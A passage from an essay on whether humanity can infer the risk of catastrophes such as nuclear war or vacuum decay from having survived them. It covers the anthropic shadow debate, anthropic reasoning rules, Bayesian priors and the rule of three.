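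Pelopidas and Egeland want campaigners to stop arguing about risk altogether. They observe that people have used the language of risk reduction to call both for deep cuts in arsenals and for new weapons and renewed nuclear testing, and that risk analysis can't settle who is right. They would rather campaigners asked directly for hotlines, a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, or missiles taken off alert, and appealed to moral commitments or "a general ethic of restraint". That may be better politics, but people would still have to judge risks. Much of the case for taking missiles off alert is that it would make an accidental launch less likely, and opponents can reply that it would tempt an enemy to strike first.

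## Whether survivors can learn from having survived

Shlegeris and Shah read the record since 1945 differently, but both treat it as evidence. The third view is that survivors can't use it as evidence, because they would find no fatal disaster in their past whether their chance of surviving had been high or one in a trillion.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to events that could destroy a planet. One is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space would spread at the speed of light and wreck everything it reached. They argue that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that such events are extremely rare. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, every observer would live in a region that had escaped so far.

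They instead used the Earth's age as evidence that survival could not distort. If catastrophes were frequent, most civilisations would arise on planets that formed early, before anything had destroyed their part of space. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded from this, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given place less often than about once in a billion years. They noted that the limit does not cover nuclear war or other man-made disasters.

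The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) that if catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting another billion years doesn't depend on when it formed. The formation date would be informative only for hazards that could also stop planets from forming, which include vacuum decay but not asteroids.

### The anthropic shadow

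Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the problem in *Anthropic Shadow*. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of past disasters that nobody could find in their own history, because they would have prevented anyone from being there to look. Geologists will never discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide hit the Earth within the last million years. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that geologists who estimate the danger from craters alone will underestimate it.

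Their model covers one period of a million years and one kind of disaster, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. The prior risk of an eruption is $P$, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability $Q$. There are two ways to end up with survivors. Either nothing erupts, with probability $1-P$, or the volcano erupts and people live through it, with probability $PQ$. Among all the histories that leave survivors, the share with an eruption in them is therefore

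$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

In the paper's example, the chance of an eruption ($P$) is 0.5 and the chance that people survive one ($Q$) is 0.1. In 1,000 reruns, 500 have no eruption, and people survive in 50 of the other 500. Only 50 of the 550 surviving populations, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past, so the true risk of 1 in 2 is 5.5 times what the survivors' records suggest. This factor grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero, so the paper puts "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

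Ćirković and colleagues used the result against a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, at higher energies than any accelerator could reach, without causing a disaster. Ćirković and colleagues replied that this gave no reassurance, since any physicist able to make the argument would have to live on a planet that had survived. They said the shadow affects only hazards whose frequency people estimate mainly from the Earth's own record. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a collision with a black hole, for example, from what they know about nearby stars, without relying on the Earth's history.

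Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, argues that if survivors tend to live where a catastrophe is long overdue, a surprisingly small human action might set it off. He calls this "anthropic fragility".

### Thomas's answer

The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the figure of 5.5 but thinks people have misunderstood it. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) starts from the principle that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have. It doesn't matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence.

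He argues that life's long survival is evidence that potentially deadly events are rare. He also argues that, given that life has survived, the recorded frequency of these events is evidence of a higher true rate, which is the effect behind the 5.5. He concludes that the two effects cancel, so survivors should think the true rate is close to the recorded rate.

We can check this by extending the model to eleven periods. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 on a million planets and 1 in 11 on another million. On all of them, people have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving each eruption.

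| | Eruption chance 1 in 2 | Eruption chance 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still inhabited after eleven periods | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one eruption on record | about 540 | about 38,600 |

Suppose a surviving population finds one eruption in its past. Survival alone favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1, because the dangerous planets have lost nearly all their people. Among the planets that still have people, 39% of the dangerous ones have a record of one eruption in eleven periods, compared with 10% of the others, so this record favours the higher rate by about 3.9 to 1. Together, survival and the record favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1 (281 divided by 3.9).

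The answer is the same for a coin, where no one's survival is involved. One head in eleven tosses favours a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a 1 in 2 chance by about 72 to 1. The two answers match exactly because, once people know how many eruptions there were, the chance that all of them were survivable depends only on $Q$. That chance is the same whether eruptions are common or rare, so people learn nothing more about $P$ from having survived.

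The 5.5 is therefore what survivors will typically find if the rate is 1 in 2. But survivors want to infer the rate from what they have found, so they have to allow for how few people survive on planets where the rate is 1 in 2. Thomas compares failing to do this to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor reads a test result without considering how common the disease is.

Thomas's answer also covers events that nobody could survive. If an eruption would kill everyone, the record always shows zero such eruptions, which led Ćirković and colleagues to call it worthless. Thomas compares this record to 1,000 coin tosses that all landed tails. The chance of heads is probably a little above zero, so an estimate of zero is probably too low, but anyone who saw the tosses should be confident that the chance is small.

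The anthropic shadow seems convincing partly because it resembles ordinary survivorship bias. Suppose a researcher looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is not evidence about the diet, because he would have found the same thing even if the diet were unhealthy. But if he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas thinks humanity's survival is more like the second case, because nobody chose our planet for having survivors.

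To test this, he imagines a Martian called Jill, who studies Earth's geology and would be alive whatever had happened here. She can clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts about Earth's history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how either of them could learn anything about volcanoes from that.

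Thomas finds the same mistake in a 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who used the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed to estimate the natural risk of extinction. Taken at face value, that record supports an annual risk of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of 7 in 100,000. They then tried to correct for the possibility that a species needs a long time before it can study its own past. In the extreme case where it needs the whole 200,000 years, their correction leaves no evidence at all. Thomas replies that they take for granted that humans lasted long enough to become observers, which is itself strong evidence of a low risk. When he includes that fact, he gets the original estimate again.

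### An objection and its withdrawal

Commenting on *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024), a post linking to Thomas's paper, Will Howard described a game in which someone repeatedly draws a ball from a jar and puts it back. If a ball is red, Jack is out. After an unknown number of rounds, the game master offers Jack a choice between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of losing. Jack can reach this choice only if he has never seen a red ball. After enough rounds, he will always conclude that red is rare and choose another draw, even if a fifth of the balls are red. Howard thought this was clearly irrational and that Jack should keep his original estimate of how common red balls are.

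A day later, Howard withdrew the objection after simulating the game. A Jack whose jar is a fifth red will misjudge it if he survives, but after many rounds hardly any such Jacks are left. Most of those who reach the choice have jars with very few red balls, so they are right to draw again. If Jack already knew that a fifth of the balls were red, he would learn nothing about the jar from surviving, just as nobody learns what is in an ordinary deck by drawing cards from it.

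Thomas expects more dispute about his premise that people should match their confidence to the known chances. If a coin is fair, he thinks, a person should be 50% confident of heads, even if the toss will affect how many people ever live. Some philosophers would first imagine a person who has no idea who in the world he is. Suppose he is unsure whether the world has 10 people or 100. If he then learns that he is Jacob, this favours the smaller world by ten to one, because he had a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob there and only a 1 in 100 chance in the larger one. Reasoning like this leads to the "doomsday argument" that humanity will probably end sooner than other evidence suggests. It can also make a person's confidence in heads differ from the known chance. Thomas would rather keep the everyday rule and not worry about what somebody so ignorant ought to think.

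### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Readers who reject this premise need another rule, and most of the debate concerns two. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) defines both. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, a person should reason as though she were picked at random from a larger population of observers, called her *reference class*. Under the *self-indication assumption*, her existence is itself evidence for any hypothesis that made it more likely, usually one that implies more people exist.

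A commenter on *How good is humanity at coordination?* showed how much can depend on the choice. The commenter's example starts with two equally probable hypotheses about how competently humanity handles dangerous technology.

| Outcome | If humanity is more competent | If humanity is less competent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone survives | 70% | 10% |
| Only 5% of people survive | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone dies | 10% | 70% |

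The commenter assumed that these outcomes occur in these proportions across many worlds, and took the reference class to be everyone alive this year in any of them. We find ourselves in a world where everyone survived. How confident should we be that humanity is competent?

Self-sampling takes the share of living people who are in unharmed worlds. Worlds where everyone died drop out because they contain nobody to sample. If humanity is competent, unharmed worlds contribute 0.70 and damaged ones 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.01, so the share is 70 out of 71. If humanity is less competent, the contributions are 0.10 and 0.01, so the share is 10 out of 11. The likelihood ratio is only 70/71 divided by 10/11, or about 1.08, so confidence in competence rises from 50% to about 52%.

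Self-indication treats being alive as evidence for hypotheses under which more people are alive. There are 71 living people under the competent hypothesis for every 11 under the other, so being alive favours competence by 71 to 11. Multiplying this by the ratio above gives 70 to 10, or 87.5%. Comparing the 70% with the 10% directly, without either rule, gives the same figure. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* likewise describes self-indication as consistent with all statistical methods based on likelihoods.

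The 52% depends heavily on counting only people alive this year. The reference class could also include people who exist whatever happens, such as earlier generations. If there are as many of them as there are people alive in an unharmed world, self-sampling gives 82%. If there are ten times as many, it gives about 87%. As the commenter explained, including these people means that worlds where everyone died also contribute to the sample, so a high death rate once again makes it less likely that a person picked at random would be alive today in an unharmed world. The self-sampling rule has no criterion for whom to count, which the commenter took as a reason to distrust it.

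Whether self-sampling and self-indication agree can also depend on the number of planets. In the discussion of Thomas's paper, a commenter called trammell considered a single planet that lasts at most two periods. The risk of extinction after the first is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. Under both rules, people who reach the second period should give the higher risk a probability of 5/14, or about 35.7%. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that with two such planets self-sampling gives 38.5%, while self-indication still gives 35.7%.

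Trammell replied that even this small gap is not an anthropic shadow. Self-sampling makes people more pessimistic in the first period, because of the doomsday argument, and some of the extra pessimism remains in the second. Survival lowers their estimate of the risk at least as much as ordinary evidence would. Finnveden found this convincing. The two agreed that a real shadow would probably need a reference class that changes over time and includes only people at the same stage of history as oneself. Neither knew of anyone who had argued for using such a class. Toby Crisford's earlier *Against Anthropic Shadow* reached a similar conclusion.

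The blogger Scott Alexander was less willing to dismiss the shadow. He noted that most planets can't support life, and that nobody finds it surprising to live on one that can. He thought the shadow might still hold if there are many planets and one accepts strange reference classes, and that any theory in this area requires accepting something strange. The third view still seems tenable under particular assumptions about whom to count, but it no longer follows simply from the fact that the dead can't ask questions.

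### Many worlds and nuclear war

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay by a philosophy undergraduate, makes these assumptions openly. It is named after an argument for the existence of God, which holds that the constants of physics seem finely adjusted to allow life and that this is a sign of design. A common reply is that if there are many universes with different constants, some will allow life by chance, and observers will find themselves only in those. The essay applies this reply to nuclear peace. If there are many versions of the Earth since 1945, the peaceful ones contain most of the people, so a person living in peace need not attribute the peace to good safeguards.

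The essay illustrates this with two volcanic islands. One has erupted recently and has 10 people left, while the other has not and has 20. Half the islands have erupted, but only a third of the people live on one that has. The essay then assumes that a nuclear war would kill 95% of humanity. If half of all worlds have had such a war, about 95% of people now alive are in worlds that have not. People in peaceful worlds stay in the majority until more than 95% of worlds have had the war.

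The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that peace would not be surprising if the risk were high, just as it would not be if the risk were low. The essay bases its case for a high risk on four accidents and crises. It treats each as a coin toss because nobody knows the real odds, which gives a 6.25% chance that all four would end well. It then supposes, for the sake of argument, that the overall chance of a catastrophe before 2020 was 95%.

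The reference class is also narrow, covering only humans living in the 2020s in worlds that were identical until the first nuclear test. Adding enough people from other times would make a large difference, though the author argues that it would make little. The author's reason is that with a 95% risk, the average world would have 0.78 billion people in 2020, not far below the 1 billion alive in 1820, so nobody should be very surprised to be living in the later period. But the relevant comparison is with the hypothesis that nuclear weapons are safe. Under that hypothesis the average world would have about 8 billion people in 2020, all of them at peace, compared with only about 0.4 billion at peace under the risky hypothesis. If the reference class includes enough people from other times, living in a peaceful 2020s therefore favours the safe hypothesis by nearly 20 to 1, close to the ratio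 that ordinary reasoning gives when comparing no risk with a 95% risk.

### Disasters that most people survive

Even the narrowest reference class makes little difference if a disaster would leave most people alive to remember it. Shah made this point in reply to a commenter who raised selection effects. He thought nuclear and biological disasters were far more likely to kill 10% of humanity than 90% or more. Shlegeris also thought that a nuclear war could quite easily have left survivors, so the fact that none happened still counted against him for having expected one.

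The friend's two hypotheses about the drunk driver show how quickly the effect shrinks. Suppose they are about a global disaster that did not happen, with a risk of either 50% or 5%. Ordinary reasoning gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9 in favour of the lower risk. The table shows what self-sampling gives across many worlds, counting only people alive afterwards.

| Share of people the disaster would kill | Likelihood ratio for the lower risk |
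|---|---|
| 10% | 1.81 |
| 25% | 1.68 |
| 95% | 1.05 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

Anders Sandberg, one of the three people who named the anthropic shadow, has tried to estimate its size for nuclear war. In *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he explained that he began by treating every annual risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updated on 70 years without a nuclear war. He put the result at between 0.1% and 1% a year, which is a little low, because the same starting point gives a median of just under 1% and a mean of about 1.4%. When Robert Wiblin asked how much the shadow would raise the figure, Sandberg said the risk was "probably not even twice as high".

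Sandberg argued from the dates of near misses. If a nuclear war would kill everyone, most histories that came close to one would have left no observers. Survivors should then find few near misses in the years when arsenals were largest, because a war was most likely to kill everyone then. The record shows roughly the opposite, so he concluded that the selection effect was mild. He called this "a very weak update" and thought the chance of a mistake in such an argument was tremendously high.

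Sandberg's factor of two can be checked without near misses by taking his starting point and 70 years of peace, then applying the self-sampling rule to many worlds, counting only people alive now. If a nuclear war would kill 25% of humanity, the mean estimate rises from 1.4% to 1.5% a year. With the 95% death toll in *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, it rises to 2.7%, slightly less than double. At 99% it reaches about 3.6%, and if a war would kill everyone, 70 years of peace would not move the estimate from its starting point. Sandberg's figure therefore holds even on assumptions that favour the anthropic shadow, as long as at least one person in twenty would survive the war.

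## How much one good outcome can show

If survivors can treat their survival more or less like ordinary evidence, we can ask how strong that evidence is. The drunk driver's friend compared a 50% risk with a 5% risk and got a likelihood ratio of 1.9. The ratio depends on which risks are compared, but it has an upper limit, which is low for most risks.

Suppose someone claims that the prior risk of a disaster was $p$, and the disaster doesn't happen. The opponent who gains most is one who said there was no risk at all. That opponent gave the good outcome a probability of 1, while the first person gave it $1-p$, so the likelihood ratio in favour of "no risk" is

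$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

An opponent who allowed for some risk gains less than this. The last column of the table assumes the two claims were equally likely beforehand.

| Claimed risk | Largest possible likelihood ratio against it | Confidence in "no risk" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 50.3% |
| 10% | 1.11 | 52.6% |
| One third | 1.5 | 60% |
| 50% | 2 | 66.7% |
| 90% | 10 | 90.9% |
| 99% | 100 | 99% |

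One good outcome is therefore strong evidence only against people who thought disaster almost certain. Shlegeris guessed that he might have given a 30% chance to what happened after 1945, which implies a 70% risk of nuclear use. The outcome favours even a forecast of certain peace over his by a factor of only 3.3.

Hellman's chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* reports two estimates of the risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy put it at 1 in 100, and Kennedy put it between one in three and even. Suppose someone initially finds 1% and one in three equally believable. Peace had a probability of 0.99 on the first figure and 0.667 on the second, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.5, and her even odds become about 60:40 in favor of the 1% figure. Her overall estimate of the risk in that crisis falls from 17% to 14%. If she had compared 1% with an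 even chance of war, she would have ended at about 66:34.

War would have changed her view much more. It was 33 times as probable on the higher figure, so if she had survived, she would have become 97% confident in that figure. Before the crisis ended, she had an 83% chance of shifting slightly towards the lower figure and a 17% chance of shifting a lot towards the higher one. These shifts must cancel out on average, because if she could predict that the evidence would make her more confident in one figure, she should already be more confident in it. When everyone already thinks a disaster is improbable, they all expect the good outcome and can't learn much from it.

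### Someone who already knows the chance

She learned something from the peaceful outcome only because she was unsure of the risk. To see why, let $m$ be her average estimate of the risk beforehand, and let $v$ be the variance of her belief, which measures how widely the risks she considers possible are spread around that average. After a good outcome, each possible risk $p$ keeps a weight in proportion to $1-p$, the chance it gave to that outcome. Her new average is therefore the average of $p(1-p)$ divided by the average of $1-p$. Since the average of $p^2$ is $m^2+v$, this comes to

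$$\frac{m-m^2-v}{1-m} = m-\frac{v}{1-m}$$

If an observer's probability distribution for the risk has mean $m$ and variance $v$, one good outcome lowers her estimate of the risk from $m$ by $v/(1-m)$. If she already knows the risk, $v$ is zero and her estimate doesn't change, whether the risk was 1% or 90%.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, illustrates this with two versions of a dinner party. Each guest has to pick a revolver from a box, put it to their head and pull the trigger. In the first version, half the revolvers are empty and half have bullets in all six chambers. The host then offers each survivor a bet that costs $60 and pays $100 if their gun is empty. The survivor should accept, because a gun that didn't fire must be one of the empty ones.

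In the second version, every revolver has three bullets and three empty chambers. The host makes the same offer, but this time looks into one chamber at random and pays if it is empty. The guest should refuse. Half the gun's chambers still hold bullets, so the bet has even odds of winning $40 or losing $60.

In both versions, the guest had a 50% chance of surviving, and survived. The first guest thought the risk was either 0 or 1, so surviving showed that it was 0. In the formula, $m$ is 1/2 and $v$ is 1/4, so the estimate falls by 1/2, to zero. For the second guest, $v$ is zero, so surviving reveals nothing about the gun and the estimate stays at 1/2.

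Most real cases lie between these two, as does another of Dynomight's examples, in which one bag holds nine blue marbles and one red, and another holds one blue and nine red. A player picks a bag without knowing which it is, draws one marble and puts it back. If the marble is blue, the player should be 90% confident of having the mostly blue bag, and the chance that the next marble is red falls from 50% to 18%. Dynomight adds that the best decision after seeing a blue marble would be the same if the host killed everyone who drew a red one. This agrees with Thomas, and it is why Dynomight thinks arguments about whether to learn from survival are really about how confident people were beforehand.

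Baron and Hershey make the same distinction with their two decks of cards. They add that people can use what they learn this way only within a sequence of similar decisions. The man's safe arrival comes too late to help him decide whether to drive that night, although he may use it as weak evidence the next time.

### Admitting that it could have gone either way

Suppose the man's friend reminds him of the van that swerved, and he answers, "All right, it could easily have gone the other way. But it didn't, so it can't have been that dangerous." He has contradicted himself. If the outcome could easily have gone the other way, it was not robust to chance, so the prior risk was substantial. Like the guest whose gun has three bullets, he can't use his good outcome to argue that the risk was small.

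The same applies to an official who says that the world came very close to war in 1962 and then cites the peaceful ending as proof that nuclear deterrence is safe. He can withdraw the first claim or argue that something has changed since, but he can't keep both claims about the same event.

A good outcome is some evidence that the risk was small. Critics sometimes say it is no evidence because the outcome was lucky, but whether it was lucky is the point in dispute. Suppose a critic is 80% sure that the risk in 1962 was one in three and thinks it was otherwise 1%. Peace should lower her confidence in the higher figure to about 73%. She can still reasonably believe that the world was lucky, but slightly less firmly than before.

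How much a good outcome weakens a critic's claim depends on how dangerous she said the event was. It barely weakens a claim that the risk was 10%, but it greatly weakens a claim that the risk was 90%. A critic who makes the stronger claim therefore needs correspondingly good evidence from other sources, such as the orders people gave or the state of the equipment.

### Long records

Many good outcomes can add up to strong evidence even if each is weak. In a comment on *How good is humanity at coordination?*, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a dialogue that opens with the argument that nuclear war must be very unlikely, and so isn't worth worrying about, because people have survived the danger for 60 years. If the years are independent and each carries the same risk $p$, the limit of $1/(1-p)$ for one year becomes $1/(1-p)^n$ after $n$ years without nuclear war.

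Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955 and counts 66 years without a nuclear war. He calculates how likely that would be if the annual risk were 10% or 3%. The other two rows of the table use the same method.

| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 66 clear years |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 0.1% |
| 3% | 13% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 94% |

The record is good evidence against a risk of 10% a year. It doesn't rule that figure out, because the record would then be a one-in-a-thousand event, which Hellman calls "rare, but not a miraculous" one. But the record barely helps distinguish 1% from 0.1%, because the likelihood ratio between them is only 1.8. That difference matters a great deal in practice, since a child born today would have a better than even chance of seeing a nuclear war in their lifetime at 1% a year, compared with about 8% at 0.1%.

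These comparisons use only a few possible risks. Statisticians who want to allow for every value between 0 and 1 often use a *beta distribution*, a curve whose height at each risk $p$ is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. The numbers $a$ and $b$ set its shape, and its average is $a/(a+b)$. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain that holding such a prior is equivalent to having already watched $a+b$ trials and seen $a$ disasters. Each clear year multiplies the height of the curve by another $1-p$, so after $n$ clear years Beta($a$, $b$) has become Beta($a$, $b+n$), with an average of

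$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}$$

The estimate halves once the real record is as long as the imagined one.

Dynomight's example starts in October 1962. It assumes a 4% chance each year of a crisis as severe as the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a 25% chance that such a crisis would end in nuclear war, so the annual risk of nuclear war is 1%. Sixty-two years then pass without one. The table shows how three people who all started from 1% should respond.

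| Prior | Imagined experience | Estimate after 62 clear years | After 1,000 clear years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(100, 9900) | 100 wars in 10,000 years | 0.99% | 0.91% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1 war in 100 years | 0.62% | 0.09% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | a tenth of a war in 10 years | 0.14% | 0.01% |

Dynomight gets 0.986% with a narrow prior and 0.637% with a broad one, close to the first two rows. If these priors were also beta distributions, the broad one would be equivalent to about 109 years of imagined experience and the narrow one to more than 4,000.

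Dynomight argues that the broad prior is the reasonable one, because the politics that might lead to nuclear war are far too complicated for anyone to be sure that the risk is almost exactly 1%. That seems right. Someone can count a deck of cards and be certain about it, but nobody has 10,000 years' experience of nuclear deterrence or any other basis for such confidence.

How much 62 years should change an estimate depends on how broad the prior is. Dynomight also concludes that they call for only "a small adjustment", but they reduce the estimate of the person in the last row by a factor of seven. That person thinks the risk is probably negligible but might be several per cent, like a guest who suspects that the box holds mostly empty revolvers and a few fully loaded ones. An optimist who believes in Shah's unknown filter, and thinks that it either works or doesn't, may well have this kind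 of prior. Two people can therefore start from the same average risk, agree on every fact about the record, and reach very different estimates without either making a mistake.

Strong prior reasons can also justify giving a short record little weight. Dynomight imagines taking up "free solo chainsaw juggling" every weekend, and announcing after a few months without an accident that it is perfectly safe. A friend would be right to disagree, because everything people know about chainsaws suggests that juggling them is dangerous, and a few months of weekends is not enough evidence to outweigh that. The friend might instead reply that a dead juggler couldn't have made the announcement, but that is a poor reason for the same conclusion.

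### The rule of three

People who can't agree on a prior can still work out which levels of risk are hard to reconcile with a clean record. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and starts putting low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks in ordinary beds. After six months, none of the first 100 patients has had a cardiac arrest. The risk is probably low, but 100 patients can't show that it is zero.

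Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain the usual method, which they take from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and a colleague. If each patient independently runs a risk $p$, the chance that all $n$ escape harm is $(1-p)^n$. The higher the risk, the smaller this chance. The method looks for the risk at which it has fallen to 5%:

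$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\log(1-p) = \log 0.05$, which is about −3. For small risks $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*, and for the hospital it gives an upper limit of 3%. If the true risk were higher than that, fewer than one hospital in twenty would have 100 patients in a row without harm.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died because the surgeon damaged a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%. They called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on one such series.

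The approximation works well when $n$ is above 30; for shorter records we can solve the original equation exactly. With a single good outcome, $1-p$ must equal 0.05, so the upper bound on $p$ is 95%. By this standard, one crisis that ended peacefully or one safe drive home is compatible with almost any risk.

By August 2026, 81 years had passed since the last nuclear attack. Treating each year as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/81, or about 3.7% a year. A risk that high would mean a 31% chance of at least one nuclear attack per decade. The record since 1945 is therefore consistent with a risk that almost anyone would call intolerable.

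Suppose a government wants to show from its record alone that the annual risk is below one in 10,000. Setting 3/$n$ equal to 1/10,000 gives 30,000 clear years. The exact requirement is 29,956, using the version of the formula in Chang (2026), *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*. Eighty-one years is about 0.3% of that. If the annual risk were one in 1,000, there would still be a 92% chance of 81 clear years. Anyone who claims that the risk has reached the target must be relying on something besides the record, such as an analysis of how a war could start. Chang adds that no finite record can show that a risk is exactly zero.

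Some records of survival are long enough to show that a risk was small. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's 200,000-year history to conclude that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the annual risk were 1 in 14,000, humans would have had less than one chance in a million of lasting this long. If it were 1 in 87,000, they would have had about one chance in ten. The rule of three gives a bound between the two, about 1 in 67,000. Using the longer history of the genus *Homo*, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the risk below 1 in 870,000.

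It is a mistake to use the upper bound as an estimate of the risk. Winkler and colleagues show this with the case of Casey, Smith's newborn daughter. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder, which affected about 1 baby in 250,000, depended on how often the test gave false positives, and it had not given any before. With the rule's upper bound of 3 in 13,000 as the false-positive rate, her chance was below 2%. With Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of 1 in 14,000, which also drew on expert opinion, it was 5.3%. The supposedly cautious figure understated the danger because a high rate of false positives makes a positive result less worrying.

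They recommend stating a full prior instead, and warn against using a supposedly neutral prior to avoid the choice. Two common neutral priors are Beta(1, 1), which treats all risks as equally likely, and Beta(0.5, 0.5), which favours risks near 0 and 1. After 81 years without a nuclear war, the first gives an average annual risk of 1.2% and the second 0.6%. But both priors start with a 50% probability that the annual risk of nuclear war is above one half, which nobody believes.

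### Years that are not separate trials

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a textbook extract, notes that the rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability. Years of nuclear peace are not independent of one another, and the probability of war changes from year to year.

Independence matters most. Suppose a guest picks one of the revolvers with three bullets, but the cylinder has jammed, so every pull of the trigger hits the same chamber. If the first pull is safe, so are the next 61. An observer who thought the cylinder was spinning each time would conclude that the gun was almost certainly empty, because a half-loaded gun would have had less than one chance in a billion billion of not firing in 62 pulls. In fact the chance was one in two, because all 62 pulls amount to one trial. The risk goes back to 50% as soon as somebody spins the cylinder.

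Successive years are somewhat like the jammed gun, because the same leaders, alliances and warning systems often last for many years. If one cautious leader stays in office for ten peaceful years, those years are mostly evidence about that leader. Counting them as ten separate draws exaggerates how much they show about leaders in general.

If the years were independent, the rule still gives a valid upper bound for the average risk even if some years were much more dangerous than others, because a run of clear years is no more probable than it would be under a constant risk with the same average. But few of the years may have had a risk close to that average. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably held more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years he considered, although it made up only 0.13% of the time. On his figures, that month was more than 75 times as dangerous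 as the average month.

The starting date is another weakness. People count from August 1945 because the last nuclear attack took place then, which guarantees that the record begins without an attack. If we count 1945 as a year with an attack, the upper bound rises from under 4% to nearly 6%. There is a good argument for leaving 1945 out, since only one country had the bomb at the time, but anyone who leaves it out should make that argument rather than simply start the count after the attack.

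Research on ordinary wars shows how slowly a record of good outcomes becomes strong evidence. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) estimates how long the relative peace since the Second World War would have to last to be compelling evidence that the underlying rate of war has changed. It simulates future wars using a model in which that rate stays constant, and compares them with the post-war pattern of one large war every 12.8 years on average. The pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before it fell outside the range expected from chance, by the usual 95% standard.

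That doesn't show that nothing changed, because a record can be too short to prove a real improvement. The study describes its results as consistent with real changes in international politics, and studies using other methods have found some. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites several that place a possible turning point around 1950.

The dangerous occasion is often a better unit to count than the year. The choice makes little difference when such occasions are frequent and regular. If the 81 years had contained 1,000 evenly spread false alarms, the rule would give an upper bound of 0.3% per alarm, which at about 12 alarms a year is the same 3.7%. The choice matters a great deal when the occasions are rare. In Dynomight's example, the 1% combines a severe crisis every 25 years with a 25% chance that it ends in war. If no crisis as severe as the Cuban one has happened since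 1962, the years since then are evidence that such crises happen less than once every 25 years. But they give no reason to lower the 25%, because they include no further crisis whose outcome could be observed.

This affects Hellman's own estimate of roughly 1% a year. He rejects 0.1% as too low because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before there was a serious danger of destroying civilisation. At the past rate of one major crisis in 66 years, that period would contain about 15 crises, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. If each crisis carried a one-in-three risk, the chance of all 15 ending peacefully would be only about 0.2%, and he would clearly be right. With Bundy's risk of 1 in 100, that chance would be 86%. Hellman's argument therefore depends on the risk per crisis, and we can't determine that risk from one crisis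 that ended well.

Counting more events as crises adds only a little evidence. In *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, Graves counts two, the Cuban crisis and the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and uses a Beta(8, 10) distribution, with an average of 44%, for the chance that such an incident leads to nuclear war. If two more incidents of the same kind ended peacefully, the average would fall to 40%.

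## Whether near misses should raise or lower the estimate

Two more crises that ended peacefully would lower Graves's estimate of the danger per crisis from 44% to 40%, but they would also show that crises happen more often than the record had suggested. People alarmed by near misses are usually thinking about how often they happen, while people reassured by them are thinking about how they ended.

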